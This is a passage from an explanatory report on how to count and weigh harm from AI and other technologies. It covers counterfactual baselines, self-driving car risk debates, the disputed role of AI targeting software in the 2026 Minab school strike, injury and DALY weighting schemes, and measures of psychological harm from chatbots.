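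Their figure for Treatment 1 comes from comparing it with both Treatment 2 and doing nothing. If the two treatments work independently, Treatment 2 would have cured four in five of the 20 percent who die under Treatment 1, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent.

Comparing everything with doing nothing also implies, oddly, that a doctor who refuses to treat anyone harms nobody, even though half the patients die. Beckers and colleagues' method gives the more sensible answer that refusing treatment harms 46 percent of patients, which is the 50 percent who die minus the 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4 percent whom neither treatment would have saved.

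With this method, however, the measured harm depends on which alternatives are considered. If Treatment 2 did not exist, the measured harm from Treatment 1 would drop from 16 percent to zero, although just as many of its patients would die. An AI company could exploit this by leaving a safer design off its list of alternatives, so the assessor should publish the list along with the result.

### Fewer deaths overall, more deaths for some

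The longest argument about what to compare and whose deaths to count has been over self-driving cars. Their makers usually cite net deaths, the deaths the cars cause minus those they prevent.

The case for a net target is that delaying safer cars lets more people die. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads. If self-driving cars were 10 percent safer than human drivers and replaced them all, each year of delay would mean about 4,000 more deaths. Nobody can name the people who would have been saved, but their deaths are as bad as anyone else's. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), which opposes relying on this argument alone, traces its popularity to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves. It also cites a German ethics commission, which concluded, also in 2017, that licensing automated driving is unjustifiable unless it promises less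 harm than human driving. The commission also called for minimising the risk to vulnerable road users, so net harm was not its only test.

Some of Koopman and Widen's objections are about measurement. A new robotaxi on dry city streets is safer than the average human-driven car partly because the average includes twelve-year-old cars, snow and drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A fair comparison has to match the roads, weather and vehicles. Otherwise, a safety gain from automatic emergency braking could be attributed to the driving software, even if the software made the car more dangerous.

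Traffic deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a self-driving fleet is safer than average. The US has about one death per 74 million miles driven. Even if a fleet killed nobody, it would have to drive about 220 million miles before one could be 95 percent confident that its death rate was below that average. A software update partway through could make the earlier miles a poor guide to the later ones.

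Even with perfect data, people could still object to a technology that reduces total deaths but kills more people in one group. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept self-driving cars if they killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The table applies those two changes to invented starting figures.

| | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with self-driving cars | Change |
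|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 5,000 | 4,000 | −1,000 |
| Pedestrians | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
| Total | 6,000 | 5,100 | −900 |

The net figure of 900 lives saved is accurate, but it doesn't show the extra risk to pedestrians, who may never ride in the cars. Even the separate rows are net figures. The extra 100 pedestrian deaths could be 100 new deaths and none prevented, or 400 new deaths and 300 prevented. Similarly, the "10 extra suicides" in Scenario A could mean that the chatbot led 10 people to kill themselves and saved nobody, or that it led 60 to kill themselves and saved 50. Comparing death rates shows only the net change, so a gross count of new deaths requires investigating individual cases.

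In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a more extreme case. Self-driving cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He expects the public to be outraged. Outrage alone does not show that the change was bad, since 30,000 fewer people died. But engineers could presumably fix the fault that causes the remaining deaths, which would save another 10,000 lives. The 30,000 lives already saved are a reason not to go back to human drivers, but they do not justify leaving the fault in place.

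Goodall's case is harder, because there may be no design that protects the occupants without endangering the pedestrians. Koopman would require self-driving cars to be no worse than human drivers overall and not to raise the risk substantially for any identifiable group. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding up everyone's harm, then adding a penalty if a group listed in advance suffers disproportionately. A large enough penalty brings this close to Koopman's rule, but saving enough lives can outweigh a smaller one. Koopman rejects weighted totals because they let safety gains for one group offset losses for another. However, his rule could mean losing 1,000 car occupants to protect 100 pedestrians. Under either approach, reporting the change for each group as well as the total lets readers see who gains and who loses.

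The period and the denominator also affect the result. Some people would accept more deaths while self-driving technology matures in return for fewer later, which puts today's road users at risk to benefit future ones. A one-year count would show only the extra deaths. And if self-driving cars cause 10 percent fewer deaths per mile but are so cheap that people travel 20 percent more miles, deaths rise by 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Koopman therefore prefers deaths per person to deaths per mile in the long run.

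### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, targeting software that draws partly on Anthropic's Claude. Whether the deaths count as harm from AI depends on the counting rule and on facts still in dispute.

Even the number of deaths depends on whom one counts and what evidence one requires. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils and a six-month-old foetus, while Iranian officials had earlier reported 168. Airwars requires independent confirmation of government figures.

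The parties also disagree about who was responsible:

- **Iran** blamed the United States and Israel, as Global News reported.
- **The US government** has given several accounts. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and then said he would accept the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the investigation had provisionally found the US responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. In July, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings.
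- **UN-backed investigators** cited the strike as a possible US war crime, according to an Associated Press report carried as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The two main accounts of AI's role in the Minab school strike both point to human failures. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed human analysts for missing public information about the school and changes visible in satellite images. The compound had probably been on a target list that the US had built up over decades. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. CNN's sources, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike,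 report reveals* (2026), said that officials had ignored repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence.

Later reporting attributed a larger role to AI. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on Palantir's technology. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on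 a recommendation.

The table applies four counting rules to the deaths under two simplified versions of events. In the first, analysts had put the site on an old list, and the strike would have gone ahead without Maven. In the second, staff trusted Maven's recommendation and would otherwise have checked the site and found the school.

| Counting rule | Strike would have happened without Maven | Staff would otherwise have found the school |
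|---|---|---|
| AI was the only cause | Exclude | Exclude |
| But-for link (CSET) | Exclude, unless different behaviour by Maven would have prevented it | Include |
| Direct or indirect link (OECD) | Depends on how loosely one reads "indirectly" | Include |
| AI was used in the operation | Include | Include |

The exception in the second row could apply so often that the rule would rarely matter. The children might have lived if Maven had rejected every target with old data, but something similar could be said of almost any software involved in a disaster. An assessor who uses the but-for test should therefore specify which alternative behaviour counts, such as the system doing what its designers intended.

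Public databases already include the strike. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* hedges its account with "purportedly" and "reportedly". The OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, classes the strikes as an AI incident and describes Maven's contribution as direct. AI generated that explanation, and the page has a warning against treating it as the OECD's official view, so it is weak evidence about what caused the deaths. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the most accurate entry would be "AI used, causal role disputed", with database totals given both with and without the 157 deaths. An assessor who leaves the deaths out could still record a hazard, since a targeting process that fails to catch outdated data could plausibly lead to civilian deaths again.

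Albergotti argues that AI might have caught this mistake, and The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. But Albergotti also points out that automation allows more strikes. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike and tripled the number of strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half. Whether an assessor concluded that AI had made the war safer for civilians would then depend on whether they compared deaths per strike or total deaths.

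## Putting deaths and physical injuries on one scale

If the fault in scenario B occurs, 40 patients die and 400 suffer serious injuries. Suppose the hospital finds another fault that would kill 60 patients and seriously injure 50, and has time to repair only one. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, the fault in scenario B is worse (40 + 400/10 = 80, against 60 + 50/10 = 65). If it counts as a fortieth of a death, the new fault is worse (60 + 50/40 = 61.25, against 40 + 400/40 = 50). The hospital therefore needs to decide how much a serious injury counts relative to a death.

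Other fields have used such rates for decades. Rail and road authorities count each injury as a fraction of a death, and health researchers convert both deaths and injuries into years of healthy life lost. *Topic note 2 health and wellbeing approaches* (2026), from the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, gives a rule of thumb for choosing a unit. It recommends counting deaths where the main aim is to prevent them, life years where an intervention changes how long people live, and quality-adjusted life years where it also affects their everyday health.

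### Fatality-weighted injuries

The simplest method adds up deaths and injuries after multiplying each type of injury by a fixed weight:

fatality-weighted injuries = deaths + (injuries of one type × their weight) + (injuries of another type × their weight) + …

Britain's rail regulator, ORR, uses this total to measure actual harm, according to its *Health and safety across railway sector*. The weights come from RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, which lists the current set on its definitions page, *GB mainline railway*.

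| Category | Who belongs in it | How many equal one death |
|---|---|---|
| Fatality | Anyone who dies of the accident within a year | 1 |
| Specified injury | On-duty workers with an injury on a legal list, such as an amputation or most broken bones | 8 |
| Severe injury (hospital) | Passengers, the public and off-duty workers who go to hospital straight from the scene | 40 |
| Severe injury (seven days) | Other workers who cannot do their normal job for more than seven days | 100 |
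| Non-severe injury | Everyone else with a physical injury | 1,000 |

RSSB has separate weights for shock and trauma in people without a physical injury.

Under these definitions, a track worker's broken leg counts as an eighth of a death and a passenger's as a fortieth. The categories follow the British regulations on which injuries employers must report, and those regulations require different information about workers and the public. RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021) explains that the industry changed its categories and weights in January 2021, mainly to match the 2013 version of the regulations.

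Under the older set, a passenger who spent two days in hospital had a "major" injury, worth a tenth of a death, and one who went to hospital but left the same day usually had a minor injury, worth a two-hundredth. Both now count as a fortieth, which is a quarter of the old weight for the longer stay and five times the old weight for the short visit. Totals from before and after the change are comparable only if one of them is recalculated.

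Other railways use similar round numbers. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)* gives the EU rule, set by the European Commission in 2009, that one serious injury equals 0.1 deaths. A paper by Acmena, an Australian engineering consultancy, describes a national rail risk model that equates one death with 10 serious injuries, 200 reportable minor injuries, or 1,000 minor injuries too slight to report. In its worked example, an accident kills two people and causes five serious injuries, 10 reportable minor injuries and 15 non-reportable ones. The total is 2 + 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.015 = 2.565 equivalent deaths.

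These weights are conventions, and they are weakly justified. RSSB's *The Weighting of Non-Fatal Injuries (T440)*, a research project from 2007–08, aimed to develop weights with a "clear robust justification", which suggests that the industry wanted a better justification than it had. Surveys offer some support for the rough size of the serious-injury weight. *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries* asked 8,002 people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands to choose between imaginary routes that differed in cost, travel time and crash risk. Their choices implied that they valued avoiding a death about seven times as much as avoiding a serious injury.

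Weights also don't predict how many people a new system will hurt. Acmena points out that fatality-weighted injuries are a lagging indicator, which works well for established technology with a long accident record. AI in railway signalling has too little accident history, so the measure can track safety once the system is running but cannot give much confidence beforehand.

### The Abbreviated Injury Scale

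Road safety authorities use a finer scale based on anatomy. The Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) first published the Abbreviated Injury Scale in 1969 and has revised it several times since. Trained coders record the type, location and severity of each injury, rating severity from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). AAAM's *AIS FAQ's* explains that level 6 is for particular injuries and is not a code for death. If a patient dies of a level 4 injury, an assessor should count a death.

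Because the scale rates single injuries, analysts usually classify a person by their worst one, called the maximum AIS or MAIS. The US Department of Transportation assigns a fraction of a death to each level. The fractions below appear in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), and the federal truck and bus safety agency (FMCSA) still uses them in its *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025).

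| Worst injury | Fraction of a death | People per death, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| MAIS 1, minor | 0.003 | 333 |
| MAIS 2, moderate | 0.047 | 21 |
| MAIS 3, serious | 0.105 | 10 |
| MAIS 4, severe | 0.266 | 4 |
| MAIS 5, critical | 0.593 | 1.7 |
| MAIS 6, unsurvivable | 1 | 1 |

The formula has the same form as the railway one:

equivalent deaths = deaths + (people at MAIS 1 × 0.003) + (people at MAIS 2 × 0.047) + …

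Each person gets only one fraction, however many injuries they have. Each fraction is the average loss for people whose worst injury is at a given level, so it already includes the effects of their other injuries. Someone with a serious chest injury and a moderate leg injury counts as 0.105, the fraction for the serious injury, not 0.152, the sum of the two fractions.

The department would have preferred to base the fractions on what people would pay to avoid each kind of injury, but such estimates exist only for an average injury that causes a lost day of work. It instead used a 2010 study by Rebecca Spicer and Ted Miller that estimated the share of a victim's remaining healthy life lost to each kind of injury. The fraction for a serious injury is 0.105, which means the victim loses about a tenth of that remaining life on average.

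A methods document from CDC, the US public health agency, shows how this kind of estimate works. It describes impairments in six dimensions: mobility, appearance, pain, daily living, thinking and the senses. For example, a 40-year-old woman with a broken shoulder blade has moderately impaired mobility for six weeks, severe pain for two weeks and moderate pain for two more, with no impairment after the first year. The method subtracts the loss in each dimension from 1 and multiplies the results. If lost mobility takes away 20 percent of a period's health and pain takes away 10 percent, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 remains, so the loss is 28 percent. Multiplying keeps the combined loss from exceeding 100 percent.

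The fractions depend on which losses are counted. An older US analysis, *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, used the full cost of injuries and deaths to society instead of quality of life alone. It put a serious injury (MAIS 3) at 0.0808 of a death and a critical injury (MAIS 5) at 0.6682, which is less weight for serious injuries and more for critical ones than the fractions based on quality of life alone.

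The US Department of Transportation multiplies the fractions by a money value for each death prevented, which its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts at $14.2 million. An assessor can also skip this step and report the result in equivalent deaths.

### Years of healthy life lost

Both methods so far treat every death as equal. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, instead measures how much healthy life people lose. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, and the total has two parts:

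DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

years lived with disability = cases × disability weight × duration in years

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A condition with a weight of 0.2 that lasts five years therefore adds one DALY, the same as dying a year early. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), the latest results from the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates the worldwide total for 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs.

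Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, count the health people have, whereas DALYs count the health they lose. A year in full health is therefore worth 1 QALY, and being dead is worth 0. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that QALY weights reflect how much people prefer one state of health to another and often come from the country concerned. DALY weights are the same everywhere and reflect only how healthy a state is. Some analysts subtract one type of weight from 1 to get the other, but this is only a rough approximation.

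Common weights are an advantage when assessing an AI system used in many countries. The Global Burden of Disease study also uses the same life table for every country. For each age, the table gives the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country.

### How surveys produce disability weights

The first large set of weights came from a panel of ten health experts. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* describes how they rated 483 health states for the 1996 version of the study. After criticism of this method, the researchers surveyed the public, and the latest weights draw on answers from more than 60,000 people.

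*The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* summarises the surveys, which covered nine countries and included an open internet questionnaire. Respondents read pairs of descriptions in everyday language, each no longer than 35 words, and chose the healthier option. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* used this method for 255 health states in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Statisticians convert the choices into distances between health states. Two states are far apart if nearly everyone picks the same one as healthier, and about equally bad if opinion splits evenly.

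These comparisons cannot measure how close any state is to death, because both people in each pair are alive. The surveys therefore also asked respondents to compare a programme that saves lives with one that prevents a disease. If people think that preventing 1,000 deaths does as much good as preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong condition, the weight of that condition is 1,000/5,000 = 0.2.

This last step is the weakest. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* found two studies in which the public's answers to the life-saving questions were too poor to use, and concluded that the questions were probably too complex. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* avoided the questions by taking the link to death from the 2013 global weights. This is a serious weakness for risk assessment because the answers determine how many injuries equal a death. If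 they are wrong, injuries may still be in the right order but all count for too much or too little relative to deaths.

Researchers also disagree about whether one set of weights suits every country. The 2010 global surveys found similar answers across very different countries, but Turner and colleagues report the objection that people may agree on who is healthier but not on how much a condition reduces quality of life. Some researchers therefore measure national weights. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries* (2021), Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues surveyed 37,318 people in Japan about 231 health states. In *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (2016), Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues instead derived weights from 29,770 injured patients' reports of their own health.

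### Converting scenario B

If the fault occurs and each serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, scenario B comes to

40 + 400/10 = 80 fatality-weighted injuries.

DALYs require more assumptions. Suppose that each patient who dies would otherwise have lived another 12 years (slightly more than the 10 in the earlier comparison of deaths with life years), and that each injury has an illustrative disability weight of 0.3 and lasts one year. The total is

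40 × 12 + 400 × 0.3 × 1 = 480 + 120 = 600 DALYs.

With a 1 in 10 chance of the fault in a year, the expected harm is 8 fatality-weighted injuries or 60 DALYs.

The totals of 80 and 600 are in different units, so the larger number does not mean more harm. Injuries carry less weight in the second total, making up only a fifth of it compared with half of the first. In the DALY calculation, an injury adds 0.3 years and a death adds 12, so an injury counts as a fortieth of a death. The injury would have to last four years to count as a tenth of a death.

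The DALY total also depends heavily on the patients' age, as the next table shows. The injuries stay the same in every row.

| Years lost per death | DALYs from deaths | DALYs from injuries | Total DALYs | Fatality-weighted injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (very old patients) | 200 | 120 | 320 | 80 |
| 12 (the figure used here) | 480 | 120 | 600 | 80 |
| 30 (middle-aged patients) | 1,200 | 120 | 1,320 | 80 |
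| 60 (young patients) | 2,400 | 120 | 2,520 | 80 |

A fault in a children's ward could therefore cause almost eight times as many DALYs as the same fault in a ward for the very old. The disability weight affects the total much less. Halving it to 0.15 gives 540 DALYs, and doubling it to 0.6 gives 720. An assessor with limited time should find out the patients' ages before refining the weight.

Even when the ages are known, the years lost depend on the life table. A standard table might give a patient 12 more years when her doctors, who know how ill she is, would have given her five. Using doctors' estimates for everyone would reduce the total from 600 to 320. Assessors also make the simpler mistake of subtracting the age at death from life expectancy at birth, which Turner and colleagues warn against. If life expectancy at birth is 80, a patient who dies at 85 would be counted as losing minus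 five years. The correct figure is the average number of years that people who reach 85 have left.

Discounting, which gives future years less weight than present ones, lowers the total again. The Global Burden of Disease study stopped discounting in its 2010 edition, but cost-effectiveness studies of treatments often still discount, commonly at 3 percent a year. At that rate, 12 future years count as about 10, and 60 count as about 28. Two assessors who agree on every death can therefore report different totals, particularly for young victims.

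### Errors that change the total

The word "serious" causes the most trouble because each scale defines it differently. On the Abbreviated Injury Scale, "severe" is worse than "serious", but in RSSB's categories a "severe" injury has a smaller weight than a "specified" one. The table shows how scenario B changes if all 400 injuries belong to a particular category.

| What "serious" turns out to mean | Weight | Total for scenario B |
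|---|---|---|
| A member of the public goes to hospital from the scene (RSSB) | 1/40 | 50 |
| Moderate, MAIS 2 | 0.047 | 59 |
| Serious injury under the EU rail rule | 0.1 | 80 |
| Serious, MAIS 3 | 0.105 | 82 |
| Specified injury to a worker (RSSB) | 1/8 | 90 |
| Severe, MAIS 4 | 0.266 | 146 |

The highest total is almost three times the lowest, even though the numbers of deaths and injuries are the same. US road statistics have this problem too, because police sort crash victims into broad groups such as "incapacitating" and "possible injury". FMCSA uses a conversion table to estimate how many people in each police group belong at each MAIS level, then applies the fractions. An AI risk assessor who combines hospital records with police or press reports needs a similar conversion.

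Under-reporting distorts the total most for systems that rarely kill. Suppose warehouse robots cause no deaths, two serious injuries and 3,000 minor ones in a year, but staff report only 300 of the minor injuries. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death and a minor one as a thousandth, the recorded total is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, while the true total is 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. If staff later start reporting every injury, the robots will appear to have become about six times as dangerous. In scenario B, 3,000 unreported minor injuries would add only 3 to the total of 80.

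Treating a lasting disability as a short one can hide more harm. Suppose 100 of the 400 injured patients never recover and live for another 12 years, while the other 300 recover after a year. The injuries then account for 100 × 0.3 × 12 + 300 × 0.3 × 1 = 450 DALYs instead of 120, which raises the total from 600 to 930. The fatality-weighted total stays at 80 because it counts every injury as a tenth of a death, however long the injury lasts.

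The same error can come from copying the method of a national health study. Since its 2010 edition, the Global Burden of Disease study has counted the people living with a condition in a given year, whenever it began. This suits a survey of a population's health, but in a risk scenario it would leave out the disability that this year's fault causes in later years. A risk assessor should use the alternative that Turner and colleagues also describe, which assigns all the future ill health from a new case to the year the case began.

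Readers also mistake "casualties" for deaths. FRA's *Injury/Illness Summary*, a dataset from the US rail regulator, defines casualties as reportable deaths, injuries and illnesses. Scenario B has 440 casualties by that definition, so a journalist who took them all for deaths would overstate the death toll elevenfold. The term "death and serious injury equivalents" can also mislead. NZTA, New Zealand's transport agency, uses this measure to estimate how many people a dangerous stretch of road is likely to kill or seriously injure. It counts a death and a serious injury as one each, so it cannot be used in place of fatality-weighted injuries.

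### Do DALYs undervalue disabled and older people?

Critics object that measures like the DALY treat some people's lives as less worth saving. Suppose two patients of the same age each have 20 years left. One has a lasting disability with a weight of 0.4, and the other is in full health. Saving the healthy patient preserves 20 years of healthy life, but saving the disabled patient preserves only 20 × (1 − 0.4) = 12. By this measure, a safeguard that saves seven healthy patients (140 years) is better than one that saves ten disabled patients (120 years). Many people would call that ranking discriminatory, and they have a strong case.

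The problem arises in only some DALY calculations. The formula for years of life lost multiplies deaths by remaining life expectancy, with no deduction for poor health, so each of these two deaths would count as 20 DALYs. The deduction appears when an assessor calculates the benefit of a safeguard and subtracts the disabled survivor's continuing disability from it. An assessor can omit this deduction, since the safeguard did not cause the disability. The result is no longer a strict total of healthy years, but it treats the two lives as equally worth saving.

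Defenders also reply that a disability weight describes a state of health, not the worth of a person. The surveys moved partly in this direction. In 1996, experts compared the value of extending the lives of healthy and disabled people, whereas in later surveys members of the public judged which of two people was healthier. This change makes the weights less offensive but doesn't answer the objection, because a hospital that uses the weights to choose whom to protect will make the same choice whichever survey question was used to produce them.

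Deciding whose opinion the weights should reflect is harder. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people who become paraplegic suffer badly at first but often adapt, while outsiders tend to keep thinking about the disability. Weights based on patients' own reports might therefore be lower than the public's. Lower weights would help disabled people when the question is whose life to save, but would also make preventing paralysis seem less important, so no single weight can address both concerns. Critics have complained that the official weight for blindness is too low, because a blind person may be perfectly healthy and still face great difficulties.

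Any count of life years faces the objection about age. The Global Burden of Disease study used to go further by giving less weight to each year of life in childhood and old age, but since 2010 it has counted a year the same at any age. Defenders of counting life years can also argue that everyone who lives long enough is young first and old later, so a rule that favours the young does not permanently favour one group of people over another. But an eighty-year-old patient is still worse off if her hospital leaves a dangerous fault in place because of her age.

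Turner and colleagues argue that trade-offs would still be necessary without these measures, and describe several ways to adjust them. Some health bodies give extra weight to benefits for severely ill people, and some analysts report how benefits are spread across social groups. The US Department of Transportation avoids the issue for deaths by giving each the same value regardless of age. When a policy particularly affects infants, older people or disabled passengers, the department's analysts must tell decision-makers without changing the value.

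The department also tells analysts to state the benefits of preventing deaths and injuries separately as well as together. For scenario B, an analyst would publish the 40 deaths and 400 injuries next to the 80 fatality-weighted injuries and the 600 DALYs, along with the patients' ages. A reader who rejects the weights can then recalculate with different ones.

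## Measuring psychological harm

The weights for physical injuries leave out most of the harm in scenario A, where the companion chatbot causes 10 extra suicides and 2,000 extra six-month episodes of severe depression. Any count of deaths includes the suicides, but a scale for injuries such as broken bones and chest wounds does not cover depression. An assessor has to decide whether depression is a safety matter at all, choose a measure for it, and work out how much of it the chatbot caused, which is by far the hardest step.

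### Does it belong under safety?

Safety engineers have traditionally worked to prevent physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for this. Nearly everyone agrees that physical harm is bad, it is easy to observe and count, and the systems of the 1950s to 1980s could do little other harm. Engineers did study mental overload and fatigue, but mostly because an overloaded or tired pilot might crash.

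Fearnley and colleagues argue that AI systems can directly cause serious psychological harm. They cite the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after long daily conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company, which denied her allegations. Fearnley and colleagues also discuss Dora, an automated assistant that holds routine telephone consultations with patients in Britain's health service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians, who are not users in the ordinary sense, see only the difficult ones and may burn out faster. Regulators of social media faced the same question about psychological harm, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 provides a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological".

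Fearnley and colleagues would not extend safety to systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. These harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so the usual methods for identifying and analysing risks do not work on them. They also worry that a discipline responsible for every social problem would lose its focus. They assign systemic harms to the ethics of AI, a broader field that includes safety.

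Others want a wider definition of safety. The UK's AI Safety Institute included biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety, and Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that safe AI must also protect human rights and social justice. The philosopher John Tasioulas, by contrast, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". He was objecting to the widest definitions, but someone who holds the traditional view could also object to counting psychological harm as a safety issue.

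The practical argument for separating psychological from systemic harm is weaker than it looks, because depression also develops slowly and depends on a person's job, family and money. A better reason to include psychological harm is that its victims can be identified and a clinician can assess their symptoms. If systemic harm is excluded for this reason, somebody else still has to assess it.

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, from brief frustration to mental illness. They set the threshold low because requiring a diagnosis would exclude much of what users go through. A system that sometimes frustrates people can still be safe, since safety requires only that the risk be acceptable. Counting the people harmed would give a moment of irritation the same weight as a psychotic episode, so a measure has to account for how severe the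 distress is and how long it lasts.

### Possible measures

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed episodes | People who meet the clinical criteria for an illness | People who never see a clinician, and distress too mild for a diagnosis |
| Symptom scales | Answers to a tested questionnaire | Rare severe cases, if researchers report only the average |
| Users showing warning signs | The share of users whose conversations suggest distress | Distress that users do not write about, and what caused it |
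| Hospital admissions | People ill enough to need a bed who get one | Illness that people endure at home |
| Suicides | Deaths | All the suffering of people who survive |
| Wellbeing-adjusted life years | Changes in life satisfaction, multiplied by time | Changes too small for a survey to detect |

Diagnosed episodes are the easiest psychological harms to measure with the methods used for physical injuries, because disability weights exist for named illnesses. Psychiatrists diagnose a major depressive episode when someone has had at least five of nine listed symptoms for two weeks. But a chatbot that persuades depressed users to see a doctor will raise the number of diagnoses while making those users better off. Interviewing a random sample of users, including those who have not sought help, avoids this problem but costs much more.

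Symptom scales are a relatively cheap way to measure psychological harm, but the way scores are summarized can hide some of it. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, scores nine symptoms from 0 to 3, and a total of 20 or more out of 27 indicates severe depression. An assessor who counts only severe cases would include a user whose score rises from 19 to 20 but miss one whose score rises from 5 to 19. Averages can hide serious harm to a few users. If one user in 100 gets 10 points worse and the other 99 improve by an average of 0.1 points, the overall average hardly changes.

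Hospital admissions and suicides are easier to verify than feelings, but they are rare. Admissions also depend on how many beds a country has, so two countries with equally ill populations can report very different admission numbers.

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If severe depression lowers satisfaction by 3 points, the loss from the episodes in scenario A is 2,000 episodes × 3 points × 0.5 years = 3,000 WELLBYs. The unit's main advantage is that it also counts loneliness and other losses that no clinician would diagnose, but this also makes it hard to use. If the chatbot lowered the satisfaction of all 20 million users by 0.01 of a point for the year, the loss would be 200,000 WELLBYs, more than sixty times the loss from severe depression. If people's scores typically vary by about two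 points, a study would need more than 300,000 people in each group to detect that change. A gain of 0.01 would be just as hard to detect, and it would outweigh the loss from severe depression by the same factor.

None of these measures is available before a model's release, but a company can test the model on simulated users. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) did this with four models. The study started from 18 real cases in which chatbots had contributed to outcomes such as anorexia, psychosis and suicide, and generated 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. Another model rated 37 percent of the replies as making harm more likely. This figure is not an estimate of how often replies to distressed people are harmful, because the scenarios came from some of the worst known cases and the rating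 model saw each reply without the earlier conversation. Like a score on a dangerous-capability test, it is a proxy measure, which can show where a model fails but not how many people are harmed.

### What randomised trials have found

Distressed people may be more likely to use chatbots, so comparing users with non-users can make a harmless product look dangerous. Assigning people at random avoids this. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups. Each group used ChatGPT in one way (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) to discuss one kind of topic (personal, non-personal or anything the participant liked). Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Questionnaires measured their loneliness,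 socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because every group used one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The differences between groups were small. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used a voice were less lonely than people who typed, with coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. The adjustment weakens this comparison because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked (6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text). Adjusting for time means the researchers no longer compare the groups exactly as they were randomly assigned.

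People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so the extra use may not have caused these outcomes. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

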